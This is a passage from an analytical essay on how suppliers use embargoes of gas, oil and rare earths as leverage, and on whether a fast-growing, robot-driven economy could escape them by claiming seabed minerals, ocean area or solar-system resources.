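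Russia reduced gas deliveries in stages from June 2022 and stopped flows through its main pipeline at the end of August. Germany bought more gas from Norway and other neighbours, opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December, and cut its gas use by about a fifth. GDP fell by less than 1 per cent over the winter. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, Hassan (2023) judged that events had confirmed the forecast, and that the shock had been serious for the chemical company BASF but not for the whole economy.

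However, Germany faced easier conditions than the forecast assumed. Bachmann and colleagues considered a sudden stop in spring, but the actual cut-off left Germany months to fill its gas stores, and the winter was mild. GDP also doesn't capture all of the economic harm. Real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since 1950, energy-intensive factories cut production sharply, and the economy hardly grew in the following two years, perhaps partly because gas was more expensive.

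Hassan stresses that the result depended on good policy, because such forecasts assume that prices still give people a reason to use less. The German government preserved that incentive by subsidising gas bills based on each customer's past use, so anyone who cut back still saved the full market price of each unit they didn't use. A government that simply capped the price would have had to ration gas, and could have lost much more.

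Russia seems to have gained more from the threat of a gas cut-off than from the cut-off itself. Fearing a cut-off, Germany kept paying for Russian gas through the first months of the war instead of imposing an embargo, which Moll and colleagues call "a major missed opportunity". Russia won no lasting concession once it cut off the gas. Germany continued to support Ukraine and agreed in January 2023 to send it tanks. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, lost most of its European market and in 2023 reported its first annual loss in more than two decades.

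### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The largest oil cut-off so far began after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by blocking most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route out of the Persian Gulf. According to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026), flows through the strait fell from about 20 million barrels a day, roughly a fifth of the oil the world uses, to an average of 2.7 million from March to May.

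Birol estimated in April that the world was losing 13 million barrels of oil a day, more than twice the loss in 1973. The oil price reached a record $144 a barrel. Even so, the International Monetary Fund lowered its forecast for world growth in 2026 only to 3.1 per cent, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2026). Without the war it would have forecast 3.4 per cent, so the loss was about 0.3 per cent of world output, although poor importing countries suffered much more than average.

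Several things reduced the impact. The market had a surplus before the war, and IEA members released 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, their largest release ever. Saudi Arabia more than doubled its exports from a Red Sea port, using a pipeline that avoids the strait. China, whose dependence on Gulf tankers had looked like its main weakness, had been filling its storage tanks for months, so it could cut crude imports by 40 per cent between February and May.

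The United States and Iran signed an agreement in June to end the war and reopen the strait, but it broke down in July. Iran was also under attack and under an American blockade for part of this time, so what the closure achieved cannot be separated from the effects of the fighting. By mid-October the region was exporting more oil across all routes than before the war. BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) reports that the IEA expected a surplus in the last quarter of the year, despite continued attacks on ships.

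### Rare earths for Japan, in 2010 and again in 2026

Oil and gas have many sellers, but in 2010 Chinese mines produced more than nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. That September Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with two coastguard ships near disputed islands. Rare earth shipments from China to Japan then stopped for about two months. The Chinese government denied ordering an embargo, and it had already reduced export quotas for all countries that summer, so the size of the cut aimed at Japan is uncertain.

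Japan released the captain within days of the first reports. But China had also detained four Japanese employees of a construction company and cancelled official meetings, so the minerals may not have been decisive. Japanese factories had stocks and lost little production. Mineral prices rose roughly tenfold by mid-2011, then collapsed as buyers used less and new mines opened.

Over the following years, Japan looked for other suppliers. In 2011 it invested $250 million in Lynas, an Australian mining company that now has plants in Malaysia and the United States, according to CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* (2026). The Japanese government requires mines it helps fund to set aside part of their output for Japanese companies. China still supplied 63 per cent of Japan's imports of rare-earth metals in 2024, and some of Japan's Vietnamese suppliers may rely on Chinese material.

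China restricted supplies again on 6 January 2026, when it banned exports to Japan of any "dual-use" product (one with both civilian and military uses) that might strengthen the Japanese military. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had earlier told parliament that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. In *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions* (2026), Benchmark Mineral Intelligence expected the extra paperwork to disrupt most Japanese companies that used Chinese rare earths, not only military suppliers.

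Customs data published by ANKASAM, a Turkish research centre, showed that China had sent Japan no dysprosium or terbium since January. China had also stopped shipping unmixed yttrium, which manufacturers use in heat-resistant coatings and chip-making equipment. In July, TechNews' *中國稀土禁令發威！氧化釔驚現 150 倍價差，西方半導體與軍工臨斷鏈危機* (2026) reported a 150-fold price gap for yttrium oxide. This gap shows that prices can be as extreme as in the earlier calculation, where halving the supply of a cheap input with an elasticity of 0.1 raised its price 137-fold.

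By October, Japanese officials and traders were warning that yttrium shortages could disrupt car, chip and weapons production within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Japan was asking the United States to help persuade China to relax the controls. After fifteen years of diversification, Japan had other sources of the more common rare earths, but not of the heavy ones. China had kept up the pressure for nine months without settling the dispute.

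### China's controls on sales to the United States

China's largest use of minerals as leverage grew out of a dispute about computer chips. In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines for making them. From August 2023 China required export licences for gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in chips, radar and fibre-optic cable. In December 2024 the United States tightened its chip controls, and the next day China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers.

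China's ban on gallium and germanium exports raised prices but did not stop American industry. Traders moved some of the metal through other countries, and factories needed only small quantities. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that losing all Chinese supplies of both metals would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 per cent of a year's output. The United States did not relax its chip controls in response to the ban at the time.

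Rare earths gave China a stronger threat. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced large new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium that keep magnets working when hot. Officials were slow to grant the licences. By May, Chinese magnet exports to all countries were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier.

The shortage affected carmakers within weeks. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week, Suzuki suspended production of its Swift, and Nissan reported disruption. These companies would gladly have paid more, because tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car, according to the IEA.

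The United States retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. In June the two governments agreed to undo much of this, and China began to approve more licences. The United States also let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a less powerful AI chip that the US government had blocked in April. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this was part of the deal over magnets. His statement is the clearest sign that the shortage led the United States to make a concession on chips.

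The worst of the shortage lasted about three months. China's total magnet exports fell by 1.3 per cent in 2025, but its exports to the United States fell by more than 20 per cent, according to Modern Diplomacy's *China Tightens the Screws on Rare Earths as Japan Ties Strain* (2026). Total exports reached a record in the first half of 2026 as China sold freely to buyers outside the United States, but *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) found that China was still limiting sales to the United States.

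### The October expansion and the truce

On 9 October 2025 China added five more rare earths to the list, along with processing equipment and some battery materials. It also claimed authority over foreign products containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value (Global Rift, *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths*, 2026). Under that rule a company in Germany might have needed a Chinese licence to sell a motor to a customer in Texas. The United States has long applied similar rules to foreign chips made with American technology.

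According to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), full enforcement could have put at risk $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China. That figure is the value of the goods that depend on the materials, not a forecast of the loss. Germany's experience with gas suggests the actual loss would have been much smaller, although manufacturers have fewer other suppliers of heavy rare earths to turn to than Germany had for gas.

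Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff in response. Three weeks later he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, and they agreed to a truce.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Given up in November 2025, for a year | The October rare-earth rules; the general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Ten percentage points of tariffs; fees on Chinese ships; a rule extending export controls to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies |
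| Kept | Licences for the seven rare earths controlled since April 2025; the ban on sales to the US military | Controls on the most advanced AI chips and on chip-making machines |
| Done in November 2026 | Extended both suspensions by two months | Tightened controls on AI chips |

China also promised to buy American soybeans. The ownership rule did restrict Chinese technology companies, but the United States had introduced it only ten days before China's October announcement. Suspending the rule returned both sides roughly to where they had been in September.

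In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20. Rare earths may have influenced that decision, but lobbying also did. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) describes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive for most of the period, as perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington of selling AI hardware to China.

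The truce now depends on short extensions. China has suspended the October rules until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban ends on 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to keep the truce, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed lower tariffs on about $60 billion of trade, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that they reached no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology. The United States had tightened its controls on AI chips shortly before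 the meeting.

China's leverage has therefore worked, within limits. It brought tariffs down, got one new rule reversed within weeks and probably helped to reopen sales of weaker chips. It has not ended the controls that most restrict Chinese AI, and the United States has added to them despite fearing another shortage. Each government can hurt the other quickly, but so far neither has gone far enough to show how much harm it could do.

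### New supply outside China

American and allied governments have responded with funding. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, and guaranteed a minimum price for its rare earths for ten years. In February 2026, according to the market research company Industrial Info, Trump announced a $12 billion plan to stockpile critical minerals. The United States has also signed minerals agreements with the European Union, Japan and others.

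High prices are encouraging production outside China. Gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to SCI, a British society for the chemical industry. A gap that large would normally attract many new producers, but China can close it at any time by granting more export licences. This risk deters investors who lack a guaranteed price like the one MP Materials has.

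The IEA finds that refineries outside today's leading producers cost from 20 to more than 150 per cent more to build and about 50 per cent more to run. One important process for strengthening magnets has only one equipment supplier outside China, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. The suspended October rules would also restrict exports of Chinese processing equipment, so China could slow the construction of rival plants while withholding the metal.

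Governments have to choose between paying for construction and supporting prices. For a typical rare-earth refinery outside China, the IEA calculates that price support would cost about $18 million a year and raise the project's annual return by 2.4 percentage points. A construction grant would cost $3.5 million a year and raise it by 1.3 points. The grant costs a little over a third as much per percentage point, but it would not keep the refinery in business if China flooded the market.

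All this will take a long time to matter. Global Rift reports that, according to the IEA, all the magnet factories planned outside China would together meet well under a fifth of world demand in 2035. Meanwhile, other governments have noticed how useful export controls can be. Altiorem's *Global critical minerals outlook series* reports that the Democratic Republic of Congo has introduced quotas on cobalt exports and Zimbabwe has restricted lithium exports.

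### If the buyer's economy doubled every year

In most of these cases, the worst of the shortage lasted months. Replacing the supplier took about a year where other sellers existed and more than a decade where they did not. If the buyer's economy and its use of the material had doubled every year, its demand would have grown by the amount in the last column below by the time it had a replacement.

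| Cut-off | Worst of the shortage | Time to replace supply | Growth in demand by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab oil, 1973 | 5 months | About 15 years, for French nuclear power | 33,000 times |
| Rare earths to Japan, 2010 | 2 months | 14 years, to reduce China's share to 63% | 16,000 times |
| Russian gas, 2022 | One winter | About 1 year | 2 times |
| Rare earths, 2025 | 3 months | At least 10 years on current plans | 1,000 times |
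| Gulf oil, 2026 | 3 months | About 8 months | 1.6 times |

No economy could keep growing like that for 14 years, so the largest figures are not forecasts. They show that an economy cannot double every year while waiting a decade for new refineries. It would have to build them in months with robots, keep buying from the dominant supplier, or stop doubling every year.

A short cut-off would also do more damage to a fast-growing economy than to a slow-growing one, because the fast-growing economy would miss out on more growth during the pause. A mineral embargo today mainly delays purchases, but it would stop most activity in an economy devoted to building new machines.

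Catching up afterwards would also be harder. Carmakers that lost a few weeks of production in 2025 could add shifts later in the year. For the fastest growth rates, Binder assumes that factories already run day and night, so they would have no shifts left to add.

Using less, like stockpiling, would delay shortages for less time in a faster-growing economy. If an economy that doubled every year cut its gas use by a fifth, as Germany did, growth would return its use to the old level in less than four months.

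Germany could also replace lost gas by outbidding poorer countries for other suppliers' cargoes, because it uses only about 2 per cent of the world's gas. But a leader that produced most of the world's output would already be buying most of what every supplier sold, so if one large supplier stopped, the others might have too little to fill the gap at any price.

AI researchers and robots would give the buyer an advantage that no past buyer had. The past cases don't show how much time this technology would save, because people did all the research and construction.

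The cases are also an unrepresentative sample. A buyer that expects to lose badly may give in to a threat before any cut-off happens, so the embargoes that did happen are more likely to involve stubborn buyers or threats that the buyer did not believe. A list of embargoes would miss the influence behind Germany's reluctance to sanction Russian gas in early 2022, for example. Suppliers may therefore have more power than their record of cut-offs suggests.

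China has used rare earths to bargain over tariffs and chip rules, on which either side could give way and still recover. The suppliers of an economy that doubled every year would have reason to demand something larger, such as a permanent share of the new wealth or a limit on its growth, because they would have to bargain before it stopped needing them. The nearest precedent for such a large demand is the one the United States made of Japan in 1941. The growing economy would be more likely to accept terms like those China obtained in 2025, when the United States gave up some tariff revenue and a new rule.

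## Who would get the resources of the oceans and space

A leader that disliked its suppliers' terms could look for inputs that no country owns. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that most natural resources are unused, and that those outside national borders have almost no value today because they cost too much to acquire. Governments have therefore never divided them up. If one country's robots multiplied fast enough, they might occupy the oceans and space before any rival had similar robots. A rival that copied the technology later might find nothing left to claim.

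### How much of the Earth is unclaimed

Shulman's argument is about area and sunlight, not minerals. He points out that states' territory covers only a minority of the Earth's surface and most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica. Both statements are correct, but they make more of the planet sound available than actually is.

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal country controls fishing, mining and energy production up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from its shore. Foreign ships can cross most of this exclusive economic zone freely, but nobody may build a solar farm there without the country's consent.

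| Part of the Earth's surface | Area (million square km) | Share | Who controls its economic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land outside Antarctica | 135 | 26% | The country it belongs to |
| Exclusive economic zones and coastal waters | 138 | 27% | The nearest coastal country |
| High seas | 223 | 44% | No country |
| Antarctica | 14 | 3% | No country; a treaty suspends all claims |

Governments therefore control the economic use of slightly more than half of Earth's surface. The American zone, at about 11 million square kilometres, is larger than the country's land. Covering it with solar panels that generate 20 watts per square metre would add 1.2 doublings of electricity to the 8.5 that American land allows. The Pacific island nation of Kiribati has about 130,000 people but controls 3.4 million square kilometres of ocean, which could supply more than 130 times current American electricity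 generation. A leading economy that ran out of land might have to rent ocean from countries like Kiribati.

Any country may sail, fish and lay cables on the high seas, and can probably build floating platforms too, but no country may claim sovereignty there. If the United States covered all of the high seas with solar panels anyway, it would have about half of the world's surface outside Antarctica, including its own land and waters. Its electricity supply could then double 13.2 times instead of 8.5. At 1.2 years per doubling, the extra area would allow less than six more years of growth.

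Solar panels on dark sea water would also add little to the waste-heat problem. But they would have to survive storms far from land, and their owners would need very long cables or a way to turn the electricity into fuel. Most of today's floating solar farms are on sheltered lakes and reservoirs.

### Metals on the Pacific seabed

The best-known minerals outside national borders are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Potato-sized nodules of ore lie on the mud there at depths of about 4,000 to 5,500 metres, according to NOAA, the American government's ocean and weather agency. The convention created the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to regulate mining beneath the high seas. *A Geological Model of Polymetallic Nodule Deposits in the Clarion-Clipperton Fracture Zone*, a 2010 ISA study, estimated that the zone contains 21 billion tonnes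 of nodules.

The table compares the metal in those nodules with reserves on land. The land figures for nickel and cobalt come from the *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026) and *Cobalt* (Ewing, 2026) chapters of the US Geological Survey's minerals handbook.

| Metal | In the zone's nodules (million tonnes) | Reserves on land (million tonnes) | Nodules as a multiple of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 5,950 | About 1,700 | 3.5 |
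| Nickel | 270 | Over 140 | Up to 1.9 |
| Copper | 234 | 980 | 0.24 |
| Cobalt | 46 | 12 | 3.9 |

Comparing the metal in seabed nodules with reserves on land makes the seabed look richer than it is. Nobody has yet mined nodules at a profit, so none of their metal would count as reserves. Ewing estimates that all known deposits on land hold 25 million tonnes of cobalt, and Stewart puts world nickel resources above 350 million tonnes, most of it on land.

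Manganese would matter most to the United States, which imports all it uses. The zone contains enough for the country to double its stock of steel about seven times. All the copper in the zone would add less than half a doubling to the growth in the country's copper stock that domestic deposits allow. The nodules contain little dysprosium or gallium, for which the country depends on China.

Nodules lie loose on the seabed, so miners would not need to drill or blast. A tracked vehicle would drive along the bottom and loosen them with jets of water. A pipe several kilometres long would carry them up to a ship, which would pump the leftover water and mud back into the sea. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, tested this method in 2022 and lifted about 3,000 tonnes of nodules.

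To double the American steel stock in four years, a fast-growing economy would have to mine about 35 million tonnes of nodules a year, more than 10,000 times what the test lifted. At the zone's average nodule density, this would clear about 6,400 square kilometres of seabed a year. Each area could be mined only once, because nodules grow by only 1 to 10 millimetres every million years.

The zone's nickel equals about 69 years of current world mine output, but it would last only about six years if world nickel use doubled every 1.2 years.

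Mining the seabed would reduce dependence on foreign ore more than dependence on foreign refineries. Stewart reports that the last American refinery for newly mined nickel closed in 1985, and that the only American nickel mine sends its concentrate abroad. Companies also face little commercial pressure to open new mines, since the world has produced more nickel than it used every year since 2022.

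Cobalt buyers have a stronger reason to want another source. According to Ewing, the Democratic Republic of Congo mined 230,000 tonnes in 2025 but will cap exports at 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027. One area The Metals Company wants to explore contains about a billion tonnes of nodules, according to *The Metals Company’s seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone*. If these nodules are typical of the zone, they hold about seven years' worth of the world's cobalt output. A buyer with access to them and somewhere to refine the metal could resist Congo's terms.

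### Who may mine the seabed

Under the convention, minerals beneath the high seas are the common heritage of humankind. No state may claim them, and countries must share the benefits of mining. The ISA has issued exploration contracts for 25 years but has not finished its rules for commercial mining. At its July 2026 meeting, members still had not agreed how to put a price on environmental damage or how to compensate countries that mine the same metals on land, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Forty-six countries want a moratorium or pause.

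The United States never joined the convention, and a 1980 American law lets NOAA license companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up the licensing. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company has since applied to explore and mine part of the zone, and NOAA scheduled a public hearing for October 2026, according to NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026). The company expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

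NOAA has also certified the company's application to explore a second area, a step towards a licence. Conservation groups sued in September because the agency had not published the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

Other companies have followed. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) reports that companies have sought or received American rights to an area of the zone about half the size of the area the ISA has set aside for mining. Some of these claims overlap areas that the ISA has already contracted out or reserved to benefit developing countries. Nobody has yet started commercial-scale deep-sea mining.

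The ISA has few ways to stop a country that is not a member. It began an inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations, and two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, which hold ISA exploration contracts, took the ISA to an international tribunal. On 18 July 2026 the tribunal ordered the ISA to explain its procedures to the subsidiaries, but did not decide the main dispute. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the order as the first court guidance on how the ISA may use its powers over contractors.

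Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the United States still has a duty to prevent pollution and to assess environmental damage before mining starts, because customary international law imposes these duties even on countries outside the convention. Mining stirs up clouds of sediment that can drift beyond the licensed area. Mathlouthi suggests that the ISA's Council could ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion, which would not need American consent. Members of the ISA's Assembly discussed such a request in July but could not agree on one.

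Other countries could have more influence through their companies and ports. The Metals Company uses a test ship owned by Allseas, a firm based in Switzerland, and has planned to process nodules in Japan. Both countries are ISA members and could forbid their firms to take part. But a leading economy with robots could build its own ships and refineries, and then probably only force or trade sanctions would stop it.

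Rights to the seabed are also cheap, as Shulman's argument would predict. In November 2026 a company bid $6 million for exploration leases covering 31.5 million acres, or 19 cents an acre, according to *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026). The leases are in American waters near American Samoa, so the United States did not have to challenge the ISA to award them. A government that expected metals to become scarce could buy or lease large areas at such prices before its rivals became interested.

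### Davidson's argument about space

The oceans are too small to make a leader permanently dominant, but space might be large enough. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that a country could use a temporary lead in technology, wealth or military strength to take control of the solar system's resources. Countries that would otherwise catch up once the leader reached its limits on Earth would then never be able to.

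About one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so collecting all of the Sun's output would allow energy use to double 31 times beyond the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Davidson assumes that raw materials would not run out first. If collectors weighed 1 kg per square metre, the whole asteroid belt would provide enough material to capture a little under 1 per cent of the Sun's output at the Earth's distance. That is about 19 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so a shortage of materials would lower the limit on energy use without changing the argument.

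Davidson distinguishes making a lead permanent from making it larger. Suppose the United States produces 90 per cent of world output when the expansion into space begins, and every country claims resources in proportion to its output. The United States would then keep its 90 per cent indefinitely. If all countries stayed on Earth and eventually used their land equally well, the American share of output would fall to about 7 per cent, which is the country's share of the world's land outside Antarctica.

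For its share to grow in space, the leader would have to claim more than its share of output. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. The answer depends on how its head start compares with the time its machines take to double. Suppose two countries send equal sets of self-multiplying machines into space, both sets double at the same rate, and neither country interferes with the other. If the first country starts h years earlier and the doubling time is d years, its share when nothing is left to claim is:

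Share = 1 / (1 + 2^(−h/d))

| Doubling time | Share with a 6-month head start | Share with a 1-year head start | Share with a 3-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | 99.98% | Almost 100% |
| 4 months | 74% | 89% | 99.8% |
| 1.2 years | 57% | 64% | 85% |
| 4 years | 52% | 54% | 63% |

In Shulman's example, machines double 12 times in a year, so a country with a one-year head start has 4,096 times as much equipment as its rival. At Binder's rate of one doubling every 1.2 years, the same head start gives it less than twice as much. The race is therefore close to winner-takes-all only if machines multiply much faster than Binder calculates for existing production methods.

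Distance would also help the follower. A trip to the asteroid belt takes a year or more with today's rockets, so the leader's machines could double in number every month only while they had unused material nearby. After that, the leader's expansion would depend on how fast its ships could travel, and a follower with equally fast ships could reach some places first.

### Whether a country could keep what it took

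Shulman describes the Outer Space Treaty as making space the common heritage of all mankind. That phrase comes from the Moon Agreement of 1979, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. All three have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which lets every country use space but lets none make any part of it its own by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it.

The Outer Space Treaty would probably not prevent a leading country from taking control in practice. A country keeps ownership of the machines it launches, and since 2015 American law has let companies own the material they extract in space. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. If these countries are interpreting the treaty correctly, the leading country could not own an asteroid, but it could cover one with mining equipment and sell the metal. Other countries would still have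 a legal right of access to the asteroid, but the equipment would leave no room for them. A country can also leave the treaty on one year's notice, though giving notice would warn its rivals.

Governments have already had a small dispute over who owns part of space. In 1976 eight countries on the equator claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above them, where satellites stay over a fixed point on the ground. Countries with satellites rejected the claim and kept using the orbit. A UN agency now coordinates most positions there in the order that countries apply for them.

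Rivals would have much more reason to resist a claim to the whole solar system. Davidson suggests that they might foresee being dominated and insist on a share, although they might accept the claim if the leader could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty. Rivals would have the best chance of stopping the leader early, when it had only a few launch sites and a few factories in space. The United States, Russia, China and India have all shown that they can destroy satellites, and a much weaker country could fill low orbits with dangerous debris.

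Nuclear weapons would make it risky for the leader to ignore such threats. Shulman thinks this protection might not last, because a country one or two years ahead could build enough interceptors and small drones to disable a rival's nuclear forces. If he is right, rivals would have to act while they still could, and a race for space could be dangerous even if nobody wanted a war.

### Orbital power and computing so far

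Companies are mostly interested in putting computers in orbit, because the computers could use the power there and send only their results back by radio or laser. A solar panel in a suitable orbit is in sunlight almost all the time and receives about seven times as much energy as one at a sunny site on the ground. The computers would also release their heat directly into space.

In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. These projects show that companies take computing in space seriously, but a test satellite with one chip is little evidence of what it would cost to run millions of satellites.

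Launch prices are a major obstacle. Launching on SpaceX's Falcon rockets costs roughly $1,500 to $3,000 per kilogram. Google's researchers estimated that orbital data centres could become competitive if the price fell to about $200 per kilogram, which they thought might happen by the mid-2030s. If a satellite weighed 10 kg per kilowatt of power, which is optimistic, launching it would cost $30 a watt at $3,000 per kilogram and $2 a watt at $200. An American solar farm costs roughly $5 for each watt of average output.

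Matching current American electricity generation would require launching about 5 million tonnes of such satellites. The world's rockets put roughly 3,000 tonnes into orbit in 2025. The energy needed for launch would be a smaller problem. If a large rocket burned 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes, each satellite would take about two months to generate the energy used to launch it.

Satellites built on Earth would save land but would still use up the Earth's metals. Many satellites have solar cells that contain gallium and germanium, whose exports China has restricted, although cheaper silicon cells also work. To escape mineral shortages, a leader would have to mine and manufacture in space, and the technology for that is far less advanced. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission cost about $1 billion and brought back 122 grams of material from an asteroid in 2023.

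### Would these resources arrive in time?

The next table compares each option with the shortage it could relieve. It assumes the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two years, and each later one takes 1.2 years.

| Option | Shortage it could relieve | When the shortage would begin | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed nodules | Manganese, nickel and cobalt | During the first doubling | Large-scale collection and refineries |
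| Computers in orbit | Power and sites for data centres | Already | Cheaper launches |
| Metals from asteroids | Copper | After two or three doublings, or 6 to 7 years | Mining and manufacturing in space |
| Solar farms at sea | Land | After about 8.5 doublings, or 14 years | Panels that survive the open ocean |

Seabed mining is the only option that could relieve mineral shortages during the first doubling, but it would not supply the metals for which the United States depends most on China. Orbital computing could help AI companies avoid local opposition and delays in connecting to the grid. But data centres would be a tiny part of Binder's fastest-growing economy, so moving all of them into orbit would free little land or electricity for factories.

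Suppliers on Earth would therefore keep most of their bargaining power through the first few doublings. A race for space could even increase it for a time, because a delay would permanently reduce the leader's share. If the leader has a one-year head start and its machines double every four months, an embargo that delays its first launches by six months would cut its final share of the solar system from 89 to 74 per cent. If its machines double every month, the same delay would cut its share from 99.98 to 98 per cent, so the supplier would have much less leverage.

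Once the leader could make everything it needed in space, an embargo would no longer threaten it. Suppliers that expected this would have reason to ask for part ownership of the space industry instead of higher prices for their metals. They would also need a way to enforce that ownership, because a leader that no longer needed their exports could stop paying them. Countries with their own rockets and space factories would be in a stronger position, since they could claim resources directly.
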